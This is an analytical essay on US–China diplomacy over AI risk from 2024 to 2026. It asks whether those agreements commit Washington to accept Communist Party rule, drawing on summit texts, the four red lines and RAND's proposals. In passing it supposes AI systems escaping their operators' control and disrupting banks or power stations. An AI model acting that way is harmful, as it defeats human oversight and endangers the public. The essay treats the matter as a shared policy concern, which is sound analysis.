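# Would US–China agreements on AI risk guarantee Communist Party rule?

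## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what a guarantee would mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. Since 2024 their governments have begun to make agreements about its risks, which so far amount to a few paragraphs of text. The risks include criminal misuse of AI, systems that their operators can no longer control, and weapons that act without a human order.

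The Chinese Communist Party holds all political power in China and tolerates no organised rival. Some American politicians deny that it has any right to that power, and American governments have at times supported Chinese people who deny it too. US–China agreements on AI therefore raise the question of whether Washington would have to give up such challenges to get Beijing's cooperation and, if it would, whether a lower risk of catastrophe is worth that concession.

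### Legitimacy, assurance and three kinds of guarantee

Party rule means the Communist Party's monopoly on political power in China. Legitimacy is a government's accepted right to rule. An occupying army can have the power to rule without that right. Challenging a government's legitimacy means denying its right to rule or helping people who deny it. An American official who tells a Chinese audience that the party does not speak for them challenges its legitimacy, while one who raises tariffs or protests against a hacking campaign disputes only a policy. The distinction is less clear in practice, since party leaders may take criticism of a particular policy, such as the detention of dissidents, as an attack on their right to govern.

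Diplomatic recognition is a separate matter. Since 1979 the United States has recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China. Recognition determines who signs treaties and staffs embassies in China's name, but it does not commit the United States to the view that the party ought to rule. Successive presidents have maintained recognition while openly criticising how the party governs.

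An assurance is a promise not to exploit the other side's restraint. Suppose China agreed to delay training a powerful AI system until both countries had tested its safety. Beijing would want a promise that American companies would not use the delay to pull ahead, and that promise would be an assurance. It concerns the restraint the agreement requires, and it would not have to include anything about who governs China.

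A guarantee of party rule goes further, and it can take three forms. A guarantee in text is a written promise to accept party rule or not to undermine it, such as a clause in an AI treaty in which each country undertakes not to seek a change in the other's political system. A guarantee in conduct is restraint that a government practises to preserve an agreement, even though no clause requires it. For example, the State Department might shelve sanctions on Chinese security officials because AI talks are two weeks away. A guarantee in effect occurs when an agreement strengthens the party's hold on power, although nobody has promised anything or held anything back. For example, Chinese television viewers might think better of the party after watching their leader settle the rules for a new technology with an American president.

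Readers can check the documents for a written guarantee. It is harder to tell whether Washington's conduct amounts to one, because that requires comparing what it did with what it would have done without the agreement, and officials seldom announce that they dropped a sanction to please a negotiating partner. Effects on the party's hold on power are harder still to judge, because that hold strengthens and weakens for many reasons at once. The documents of 2024 to 2026 therefore provide fairly good evidence about the text of the agreements but hardly any about conduct or effects.

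### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Their statements differed in emphasis. The White House wrote of the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems", while the Chinese statement listed AI among subjects for cooperation, alongside counter-narcotics (Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2023).

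The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post on the later revival of the talks, offers the explanation that the Americans treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing risk, while the Chinese saw it more as one pillar of the whole relationship, much as both sides had once used climate talks. Accounts of the agenda also differ. Brookings describes a meeting about military applications, whereas *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists the technology's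 risks, its global governance and other matters of mutual concern. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

The difference in approach matters for party rule. A government that treats AI talks as a technical channel has little reason to discuss anyone's political system in them. If it treats them as a pillar of the relationship, any political terms that govern the relationship also apply to the talks.

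Biden and Xi reached the first substantive agreement in November 2024, when they accepted the principle that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. Sun calls this a clear red line for the military use of AI. Neither leader agreed to inspections, so the principle depends on each side keeping its word. The agreement covers weapons and doesn't mention either country's political system, so it is an early, modest example of an AI commitment whose text contains no guarantee of Communist Party rule.

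Official talks then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, written in September 2026, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no official dialogue for more than two years while incidents with advanced systems multiplied.

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process, and the two governments again described the result differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's formal announcement on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily press briefing, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 17 May, reports a broader agreement between the two presidents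 that their countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity".

In nuclear arms control, "strategic stability" means that neither side has a reason to strike first. The 2026 phrase, "constructive strategic stability", is much looser. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of China specialists, traces it to "strategic stability", a term the US government adopted in February 2026, before the summit added "constructive". Xi then gave a four-part definition, which Daily News (2026), a newspaper in Botswana, carried in full, and no part of it concerns either government's right to rule. It says that cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, competition should stay moderate, differences should remain manageable, and both sides should be able to count on peace.

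Washington published no definition of its own to compare with Xi's. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu described the two governments' differing accounts of the summit as "a mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington promote deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The Chinese account in Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* supports this, as it ranks the phrase as the most important political understanding of the visit. American analysts have mostly looked for material motives behind it. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), the framework appears to be a way to extend the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. On that reading, Beijing wanted time and room for manoeuvre more than recognition of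 its political system.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments did not issue a joint communiqué. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today, a local American news site, reprinted its body as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese side published its own numbered list the next day, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the State Council, China's cabinet, also posted on its website. The table compares the two texts on the points that bear on AI, security and politics.

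| Subject | White House text, from Tulsa Today | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | Strategic stability, resting on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | The same |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No entry; "AI" throughout |
| Talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
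| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop one |
| Arms control | Trump advocated three-way talks with Russia and China | No entry |
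| Armed forces | America's military presence has kept the Indo-Pacific "Free and Open" | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible |
| Taiwan | No entry | No entry |
| Political systems | No entry | No entry |

The two texts on AI differ almost only in vocabulary. Their matching phrases about risks and benefits suggest that officials negotiated the sentences together and then worded one noun differently. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to the term "super intelligence". The US government now uses it for advanced AI in general, whereas researchers use it for a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel, but only the White House says they agreed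 on the new name.

The two governments have committed to exchange views through the dialogue and to have a channel for contacting each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. As the text stands, a government could comply without reporting any incidents.

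Neither president presented it as a limit on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that on 24 September, before the formal talks, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Beijing's account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), gives no such position. In it, Xi calls for joint efforts against the misuse of AI and says that humans must keep control of it. He also suggests that the two countries draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

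### What "respect" commits Washington to

Neither of the September 2026 texts mentions political systems, the Communist Party or non-interference, the principle that states keep out of one another's internal politics. Read literally, they do not guarantee Party rule.

The May fact sheet based the relationship on fairness and reciprocity, but by September the White House had put "respect" in front of them. On 26 September Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Chinese journalists that this means respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, for each side's core interests and major concerns, and for "the social systems and development paths each side chooses". The party-run Global Times reported his explanation in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, drawing on a Foreign Ministry release. In official Chinese usage, the social system is socialism under the party's leadership,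 so on Wang's definition Washington has agreed to respect party rule.

There are several reasons to doubt that this is a guarantee. Only one side offered the definition, after both had published their texts, and the White House fact sheet does not define the word. American officials have not used it much since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a leading figure in the AI talks, said in New York on 10 November that he wanted a relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase left out respect, which had been part of the earlier formula. One speech is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that Washington thinks it has made a solemn promise.

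Wang's wording also leaves room for argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a China Watch supplement and not the newspaper's own reporting, gives the key phrase as respect for "each country's choice of social system". People who challenge party rule deny that the Chinese public has ever had a free choice. An American official could accept Wang's sentence word for word and still hold that there has been no such choice to respect. Beijing would no doubt reject that reading.

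Beijing has stronger wording available. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* lists principles for the relationship that are evidently Chinese in origin, because they name only China's sovereignty and system. One is to "recognize the legitimacy of China's political system and development path". A sentence like that in a joint document would be a guarantee in text by any standard. The September 2026 texts contain nothing like it, although respect for the political system is one of Beijing's four red lines for the relationship as a whole.

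Washington seems to have accepted a vague word, and Beijing then gave it a specific meaning. The next time an American official criticises the party, Chinese diplomats can therefore say that the official has broken an understanding between the two presidents. The word itself does not determine whether such complaints would change what American officials do.

### Shenzhen, the action plan and Miami

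Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua published China's official summary of the meeting the same day, under the title *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi asks for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for assurance that the technology "always remains under human control". According to the summary, Xi also urged Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The White House had not issued its own summary when Outlook India reported on the meeting in *Trump Xi Taiwan*.

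The day after the meeting, Bessent described an agreement that does not appear in the Chinese readout. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him from a CNBC interview in which he described the commitment's scope in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he referred to "major military actions", and later to the launch of a major military operation. The broadest version would require a person in every targeting decision, while the narrowest would allow a machine to choose each target once a general had approved the operation.

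Xi's general remark about human control fits all of these versions, so it doesn't confirm any one of them. Beijing has not published its own wording, so the military agreement rests on an American report of a conversation. If the agreement holds, it extends the 2024 nuclear principle to a much wider class of weapons. Neither Bessent's description nor Xi's remark about AI contains a concession on party rule.

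The action plan may matter more for that question, because a written guarantee is more likely to appear there than in any agreement about AI itself. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to "map out an action plan" for building the constructive relationship of strategic stability. A longer German-language account from China Radio International, *Xi Jinping* (2026), gives some idea of the plan's purpose: Xi wanted the two sides to act on the leaders' consensus, keep their working teams in steady contact, cooperate in more areas, and carefully handle disputes they cannot yet resolve. Outlook India noted that the plan's contents and timetable were still open. The plan could be a calendar of meetings, or it could spell out "respect" as a list of things that each side will refrain from doing. Wang's definition would be the natural Chinese draft for such a list.

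None of this is legally binding, so either president could walk away from it. The two governments have signed no treaty on AI, and no clause provides for inspection. The incident channel shows how loose the arrangements are. In September both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish it, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. Bessent had also told his New York audience that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, but neither the Chinese readout nor his CNBC interview records such an exchange.

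On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The wish for a friendly summit evidently did not stop the administration from restricting technology. This does not show whether it would hold back from challenging party rule, because a chip restriction does not deny anyone's right to govern.

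Because these agreements are loose, they also provide limited evidence of what Beijing would demand in return for a stricter one. Beijing gave up almost nothing: it agreed to talk, to set up a line of communication and, if Bessent is right, to a principle that it can interpret for itself. It therefore had little reason to demand a political guarantee in return. It would have more reason to demand one if an agreement required it to halt the training of its best systems or admit foreign inspectors, but the record from 2024 to 2026 includes no such agreement.

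A fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year is due in mid-December 2026, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami. When Reuters reported on Bessent's interview on 21 November, it expected the meeting to cover the completion of the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

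## Beijing's view: respect for the political system comes first

Chinese officials say the rest of the relationship with Washington depends on respect for China's political system. Their reasoning applies especially to AI.

An AI agreement with real limits would require China to hold back a technology that may decide which country is stronger. A rival that gained a lead as a result would use it to get better terms of trade if that was all it wanted, but if it wanted the Communist Party gone, it could use the lead to remove the party. Party leaders would not accept that danger in exchange for a lower risk of accidents, so they would want to know that Washington accepts their rule before they relied on any promise about AI. Americans would reason in much the same way. No president would cap the country's best AI systems at the request of a government that was funding a movement to overthrow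 the Constitution.

The argument assumes that party leaders put their own rule ahead of other goals, and specialists on China largely agree that they do. Kaufman (2020) said in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the leadership's first concern will always be the party's survival and stability. She argued that a policy is in the party's interest only if it sustains party rule in the long term. If so, Beijing would judge an AI agreement first by its effect on party rule.

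### The four red lines

Xi made his best-known statement of this position in Lima on 16 November 2024, at his last meeting with Biden. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) records him naming four subjects on which the United States must not challenge China: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. He called these red lines "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship.

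Accounts differ on when Xi first presented the red lines to Biden. In *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs compared them to the foundation of a mansion and said that Xi had already set them out for Biden in Bali in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, believed that they first came up between the presidents in Lima, after Foreign Minister Wang Yi had raised them with his American counterpart. If the ministry is right, Xi drew the lines before the two governments had held any AI talks, so he did not devise them as terms for an AI agreement.

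The table draws on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump*, the most detailed explanation of what the lines cover.

| Red line | What Beijing is defending | American conduct it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Its claim to the island | Arms sales, visits by senior officials, closer security and trade ties |
| Democracy and human rights | Its own definitions, under which China is a democracy and development is the first human right | Criticism over Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong |
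| Path and system | Socialism under the party's unchallenged leadership | Attempts to separate the party from the people, criticism of the system, regime change |
| Right to development | Access to foreign technology and markets | Export controls on chips, tariffs |

The line on path and system protects party rule directly, and Beijing has reason to draw it. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, called on Americans to "engage and empower the Chinese people", whom he called completely distinct from the party. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and Mike Gallagher, a former chair of the House committee on competition with the party, later wrote that Washington should not fear a China "free from communist dictatorship". The line on human rights protects party rule less directly, by discouraging criticism that party leaders may see as an attack on their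 right to govern.

Chinese diplomats repeated all four red lines before both main summits of 2026. The embassy in Washington posted them as a graphic on X on 12 May, shortly before Trump flew to Beijing, the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) reported. On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in the United States, Ambassador Xie Feng listed them again in People's Daily, the party's official newspaper, according to AsiaOne's *China's US ambassador warns on 'red lines' ahead of Trump, Xi meeting* (2026).

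### Political security

The line on path and system rests on the "holistic security concept", a doctrine that Xi set out in 2014. It extends national security to eleven fields, among them military, economic, cultural, technological and nuclear security. Political security, meaning the safety of party rule and the socialist system, comes first in the list that Kaufman cites. Under this doctrine, a foreign broadcast that turns citizens against the party is a security threat in the same sense as a foreign missile. Officials therefore have no reason to treat AI as purely technical.

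Kaufman names several supports of the party's legitimacy, including economic growth, social stability and international respect. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and shut down banks or power stations would damage the first two, whoever had built it. Political security therefore gives Beijing its own reason to want AI agreements, even with a government that dislikes the party. Xi seems to feel some of this pressure. In his public remarks at the White House in September, he put AI first among the subjects for discussion. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) took this as a sign of growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology.

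### Political content as an AI risk

Chinese policy on AI risk covers much that Americans would not call safety. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of principles on the subject, in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, the country's overseas infrastructure programme. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) presented it to the UN Secretary-General. In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in "other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order".

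In the Initiative, Beijing also claimed equal rights to develop AI regardless of a country's "social system", and rejected "ideological lines" that obstruct other countries' progress. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals, quotes both passages. Under these principles, other countries would not be allowed to withhold chips from China on the grounds that a communist party governs it.

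If Washington signed the clause on social systems, it would give a narrow written guarantee. A president could still say in a speech to a Chinese audience that the party had no right to rule, but an American-funded chatbot that gave Chinese users the same message would probably break the agreement. China and Russia have proposed bans on hostile information that would extend well beyond AI.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the much more detailed rules that apply inside China. Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023 require any generative AI service offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values". Under TC260-003, a technical standard that implements this requirement, a developer must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than five per cent contain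 "illegal and negative" information. The developer must also suspend users who repeatedly try to draw forbidden answers from the model.

The effects last after a model leaves China. Wong and Fedasiuk report that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 4 June 1989. When researchers download a Chinese model and remove its basic filters, its answers still follow the political slant of its training data.

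Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that China has so far approached model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They want the United States to compete harder over global standards, which gives them a reason to stress how the two countries differ. They acknowledge that Washington shares some of Beijing's aims, such as keeping AI out of the hands of bioterrorists and cybercriminals. Human control of AI is another shared aim, since Xi has called for it repeatedly and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named runaway AI as one of two risks that the leaders should address.

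Other entries on the Chinese list protect the party. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 lists threats to "ideological safety" as a risk, and a benchmark from a government think tank scores models on how they handle "sensitive politics". Disinformation is partly a shared concern, since both governments object to foreign deception, but Chinese censors also suppress accurate reports that embarrass the party.

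An agreement could cover the shared risks and leave the others to each country's regulators. It would need careful wording, because "AI safety" in a Chinese regulation can include loyalty to the party line. If the two governments agreed to test each other's models for "safety" and adopted a Chinese benchmark in full, American testers would mark models down for discussing Tiananmen. Negotiators could prevent this by naming each specific hazard, such as help with making a pathogen.

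### Arms control and the Soviet collapse

Some Chinese strategists doubt that a communist state should make such agreements with Washington at all, because they believe arms control helped bring down the Soviet Union. McGuire reports in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe Soviet concessions to the United States weakened Moscow's strategic position. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI as this kind of arms control.

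Mark Beall, an American advocate of an AI deal with Beijing, heard a similar view in person. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls telling a counterpart in a Beijing conference room that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall does not name the counterpart or report any explanation of the remark. It may have meant that coordination weakened the Soviet state, or only that coordination failed to save it.

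Whether an American promise to respect party rule would help depends on which part of the Soviet experience Chinese leaders fear repeating. If the harm came from giving up military strength, as the army's strategists believe, the promise would not repair it, because the concession would still leave China weaker. Xi, however, blamed ideology in a January 2013 speech to senior party officials. He said Soviet officials had repudiated Lenin, Stalin and their party's own history, until party organisations stopped working and the army no longer answered to them. On that account, the danger is hostile ideas, which a promise of non-interference would address directly.

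In his September article, Xie warned against a "silicon curtain" and an AI version of "Star Wars", according to *习近平访美前夕 谢锋重申台湾等四条红线不容挑战*, a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. "Star Wars" was the nickname of President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, which by a popular account drew Moscow into spending more than it could afford. Xie did not spell out the parallel, but anyone who accepts that account has a reason to prefer an agreement to an AI race.

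### What Beijing accepted without a pledge

If Beijing strictly required the United States to accept China's political system first, it should have refused every AI agreement that came without that acceptance. The Lima meeting is the best test of this, because Xi stated the red lines and endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in the same conversation. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that China had never before made such a statement about nuclear decisions.

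The Chinese and US accounts of that meeting differ on what Biden offered. In the Chinese account, he told Xi that the United States "does not seek to change China's system". The White House account, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, omits this. In it, Biden spoke of the importance of human rights, called for an end to destabilising Chinese military activity around Taiwan, and said that Washington would keep restricting advanced technology where national security required it. He therefore pressed Xi on three of the four red lines, and Xi still endorsed the nuclear principle. Biden may well have given the assurance too, since governments often leave out of their own summaries what they don't want to publicise. But it would have been a spoken remark by a president with two months left in office, so Beijing either did not need a pledge or settled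 for one that could not bind the next administration.

The agreements of 2026 are weaker evidence. Washington made no written promise about China's system that year, but it gave Beijing little reason to ask for one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed after the May summit that Trump had unexpectedly accepted a version of Beijing's framework for the whole relationship. In *China has laid out its red lines; what are America's?* (Garekar, 2026), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that human rights and other traditional American concerns were hard to find in the administration's approach. A defender of the Chinese position can reply that Trump's behaviour in 2026 showed respect first, and that the AI dialogue followed.

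In AI talks, Chinese officials complain far more about technology than about legitimacy. McGuire says that the Chinese diplomats at Geneva in 2024 complained about chip controls. Each person Beall met complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing power and the blacklisting of companies, in that order, and then asked to move from competition to managing risk. All of this falls under the right to development. McGuire concludes that the main obstacle to an agreement is China's wish to close the gap with American AI. If so, a promise to accept party rule would gain Washington very little.

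The argument from overthrow also has a gap, because a hostile American government that would break a promise about AI once it was ahead could just as easily break a promise to respect the party. Beijing could not rely on either promise. Enemies have not always needed a promise of respect to reach an agreement. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, while each still hoped to see the other's system fail.

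### Preconditions, bargaining positions or rhetoric

Scholars disagree about how literally to take the red lines. The Lowy Institute thought Beijing could be laying down "ground rules" for what it would tolerate from Trump, a reading that comes close to treating the red lines as preconditions. Kaufman's testimony supports a similar reading of the red line on the political system, since a party that judges every policy by its own survival would not give up that survival for safer technology.

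According to the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, the red lines show what Beijing cares about, but Beijing probably doesn't expect Washington to respect them. It argues that they warn of a sharp response to American pressure and create a written record that lets China blame Washington when relations sour. In the Washington Times' *Xi Jinping's Four Red Lines Ring False* (2024), Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute dismisses them as a cynical attempt to present the party's paranoia as nationalism. But Yu also believes that the insecurity is real, and an insecure government may insist more strongly on reassurance.

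Beijing presses some of the four lines harder than others. In Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Xi raises Taiwan but not human rights or the political system. Wu Xinbo, a leading specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability. Taiwan is therefore the most likely of the four to stop an agreement. The right to development looks more like a bargaining position, since Chinese officials raise it in AI talks and Washington could partly satisfy it by licensing more chips.

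Beijing has so far used its line on path and system as a warning. Its diplomats repeat it before summits, but there is no public sign that Beijing has held up an AI agreement over it. Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to keep an agreement it valued while an American president openly called for the end of party rule.

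## The view that Washington should accept party rule for the sake of stability

Some American analysts would grant Beijing much of what it asks for regarding its political system. They want the United States to compete hard with China but doubt that two nuclear-armed rivals can control their disputes while one denies the other's right to govern.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the most explicit version of this argument in October 2025. *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) lists six conditions for a stable rivalry between great powers. One is that each side "accepts the essential political legitimacy of the other", and another is that each admits it cannot realistically destroy the other. The remaining four concern rules for particular disputes, restraint in weapons that threaten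 the other's homeland, a few shared principles of world order, and working channels for crises.

Their first recommendation is that Washington say openly that it does not seek total victory over China and that it accepts the party as legitimate. They say Beijing is too suspicious of American intentions for any statement to change its view in the short term, but officials who repeated the message consistently could improve the atmosphere for other agreements. Such language would be a guarantee in text if it appeared in a joint document with Beijing, but in a president's speech it would only be American policy, which the next president could drop.

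The evidence that stability requires Washington to accept party rule is weak. Mazarr and colleagues build on a 2021 RAND study that found two features in every stable rivalry it examined: both sides accepted some shared status quo, and relations recovered after a shock. Both are possible while a government denies that its rival has any right to rule. Mazarr and colleagues themselves note that Soviet leaders kept predicting the collapse of capitalism while they signed agreements with Washington and took them seriously. Accepting a rival's legitimacy may well calm a rivalry, but governments have reached agreements without it.

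### The AI proposals and the withdrawal

The RAND paper makes its AI proposals separately, under science and technology. It suggests that the two governments formalise the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, limit the use of AI for cyberattacks in peacetime, and deepen their talks on AI risk. Each side could also warn that interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories would bring an immediate and proportional response. A bolder proposal is for officials to identify specific ways in which AI systems could escape their operators' control, and work out how the two countries could respond together.

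None of these steps, as listed in the authors' summary, requires a statement about the party's legitimacy. The authors think joint work on loss of control must wait until relations thaw, and they hope that accepting the party's legitimacy would help relations thaw. But they report that Beijing wants relief from export controls in return for a deeper dialogue on AI safety. McGuire and Beall heard the same complaint about export controls, and a statement about legitimacy would not address it.

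Two months earlier, RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) had argued for cooperation based on interests the two governments share whatever Washington thinks of the party. Neither wants a war that begins with a misunderstanding, and neither can cope alone with terrorists who use advanced AI to design weapons.

RAND promoted its October report, *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), before withdrawing it. RAND's newsletter item of 16 October, *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), put the recommendation on legitimacy first among those it highlighted. The report's web page now has a short summary and a notice that RAND has withdrawn the document "for further review". The page gives no date or reason for the withdrawal. According to *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*, from the Indian news site The Wire, RAND withdrew the report within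 a couple of days of publication.

RAND says in a general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, that it may withdraw work to uphold its standards of quality and objectivity, or for "other reasons" that make a product unsuitable for circulation. These grounds are broad enough to include a faulty footnote or political embarrassment. RAND has not said publicly that the passage on legitimacy was the cause, so the withdrawal is not evidence against the argument. But nobody can cite the proposal as RAND's current position.

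### Tolerating party rule and endorsing it

Tolerating a government means living with it despite objecting to it, while endorsing it means saying that it has a right to rule. Promising not to try to bring it down is a position between the two. The table shows how much an American official could still say under each position.

| American position | What Washington commits to | What an official could still say |
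|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Dealing with the party as China's government for as long as it governs | The party has no right to rule |
| Renouncing regime change | Not trying to bring the party down | China would be better off under another system |
| Endorsement | Saying that the party has a right to rule | Particular Chinese policies are cruel, illegal or dangerous |

Most advocates of coexistence stop short of endorsing party rule. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State who arranged the American opening to China in the 1970s, hoped for a "co-evolution" in which each country pursues its own aims and adjusts to avoid conflict, though neither would endorse all of the other's aims. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who later became senior officials under Biden, wrote in 2019 of "clear-eyed coexistence on terms favorable to U.S. interests and values". Kevin Rudd, a former Australian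 prime minister, proposed reciprocal restraints, such as both sides refraining from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Washington ending high-level visits to Taipei while Beijing cuts back its military exercises near Taiwan. Mazarr and colleagues review these proposals with approval. None of them would require an American official to say that the party has a right to govern.

Mazarr took a narrower position in an earlier essay, *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. He rejected both accommodating Xi's core demands and pushing for regime change of the kind he saw in the writings of Gallagher and Pottinger. He feared that a cornered government would lash out, as Japan did in 1941 when American pressure left it to choose between abandoning its ambitions and fighting a war it could not expect to win. He wrote that Washington should make clear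 that success does not require the party's collapse. But he also counted political or leadership change from within China among the developments that might one day end the rivalry.

The RAND proposal goes further, but how far depends on what "essential political legitimacy" means. It could mean that most Chinese people treat the party as their government. Accepting that as a fact is close to toleration, and an official who believes in free elections could do so honestly. The phrase could also mean that the party is entitled to rule without elections, and accepting that would contradict what American presidents have said about democracy for generations. Beijing would naturally choose the second reading, much as Wang Yi supplied his own definition of "respect" after the September summit.

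ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* similarly warns about borrowed language. It accepts coexistence, as its title indicates, but warns that Beijing's phrase could become a trap for a president who feels obliged to keep repeating it. Chinese authorities use the word "stability" when they enforce order at home, so Chinese people might be surprised to hear an American president adopt it.

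Mazarr and colleagues would leave most of American policy in place. They call some of China's conduct "hostile, predatory, and sometimes aggressive" and want Washington to resist it. They would keep war over Taiwan "as hazardous and uncertain as possible for China", strengthen Taiwanese and Philippine defences, and continue to compete in technology. They would drop gestures that anger Beijing without adding to deterrence. A November 2025 commentary in The Japan Times pointed out that Mazarr and colleagues do not believe relations can be fundamentally restructured, in response to online commentators who had seen a revolution in American thinking.

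If Washington officially stated that the party has the right to govern, it could continue to sanction officials who run detention camps in Xinjiang, because those sanctions dispute a policy. Funding exiles who campaign to end one-party rule would be hard to reconcile with the statement, because they deny that right. Whether American broadcasts in Chinese were consistent with it would depend on the programme. The two governments could therefore agree on the principle and still quarrel over each case.

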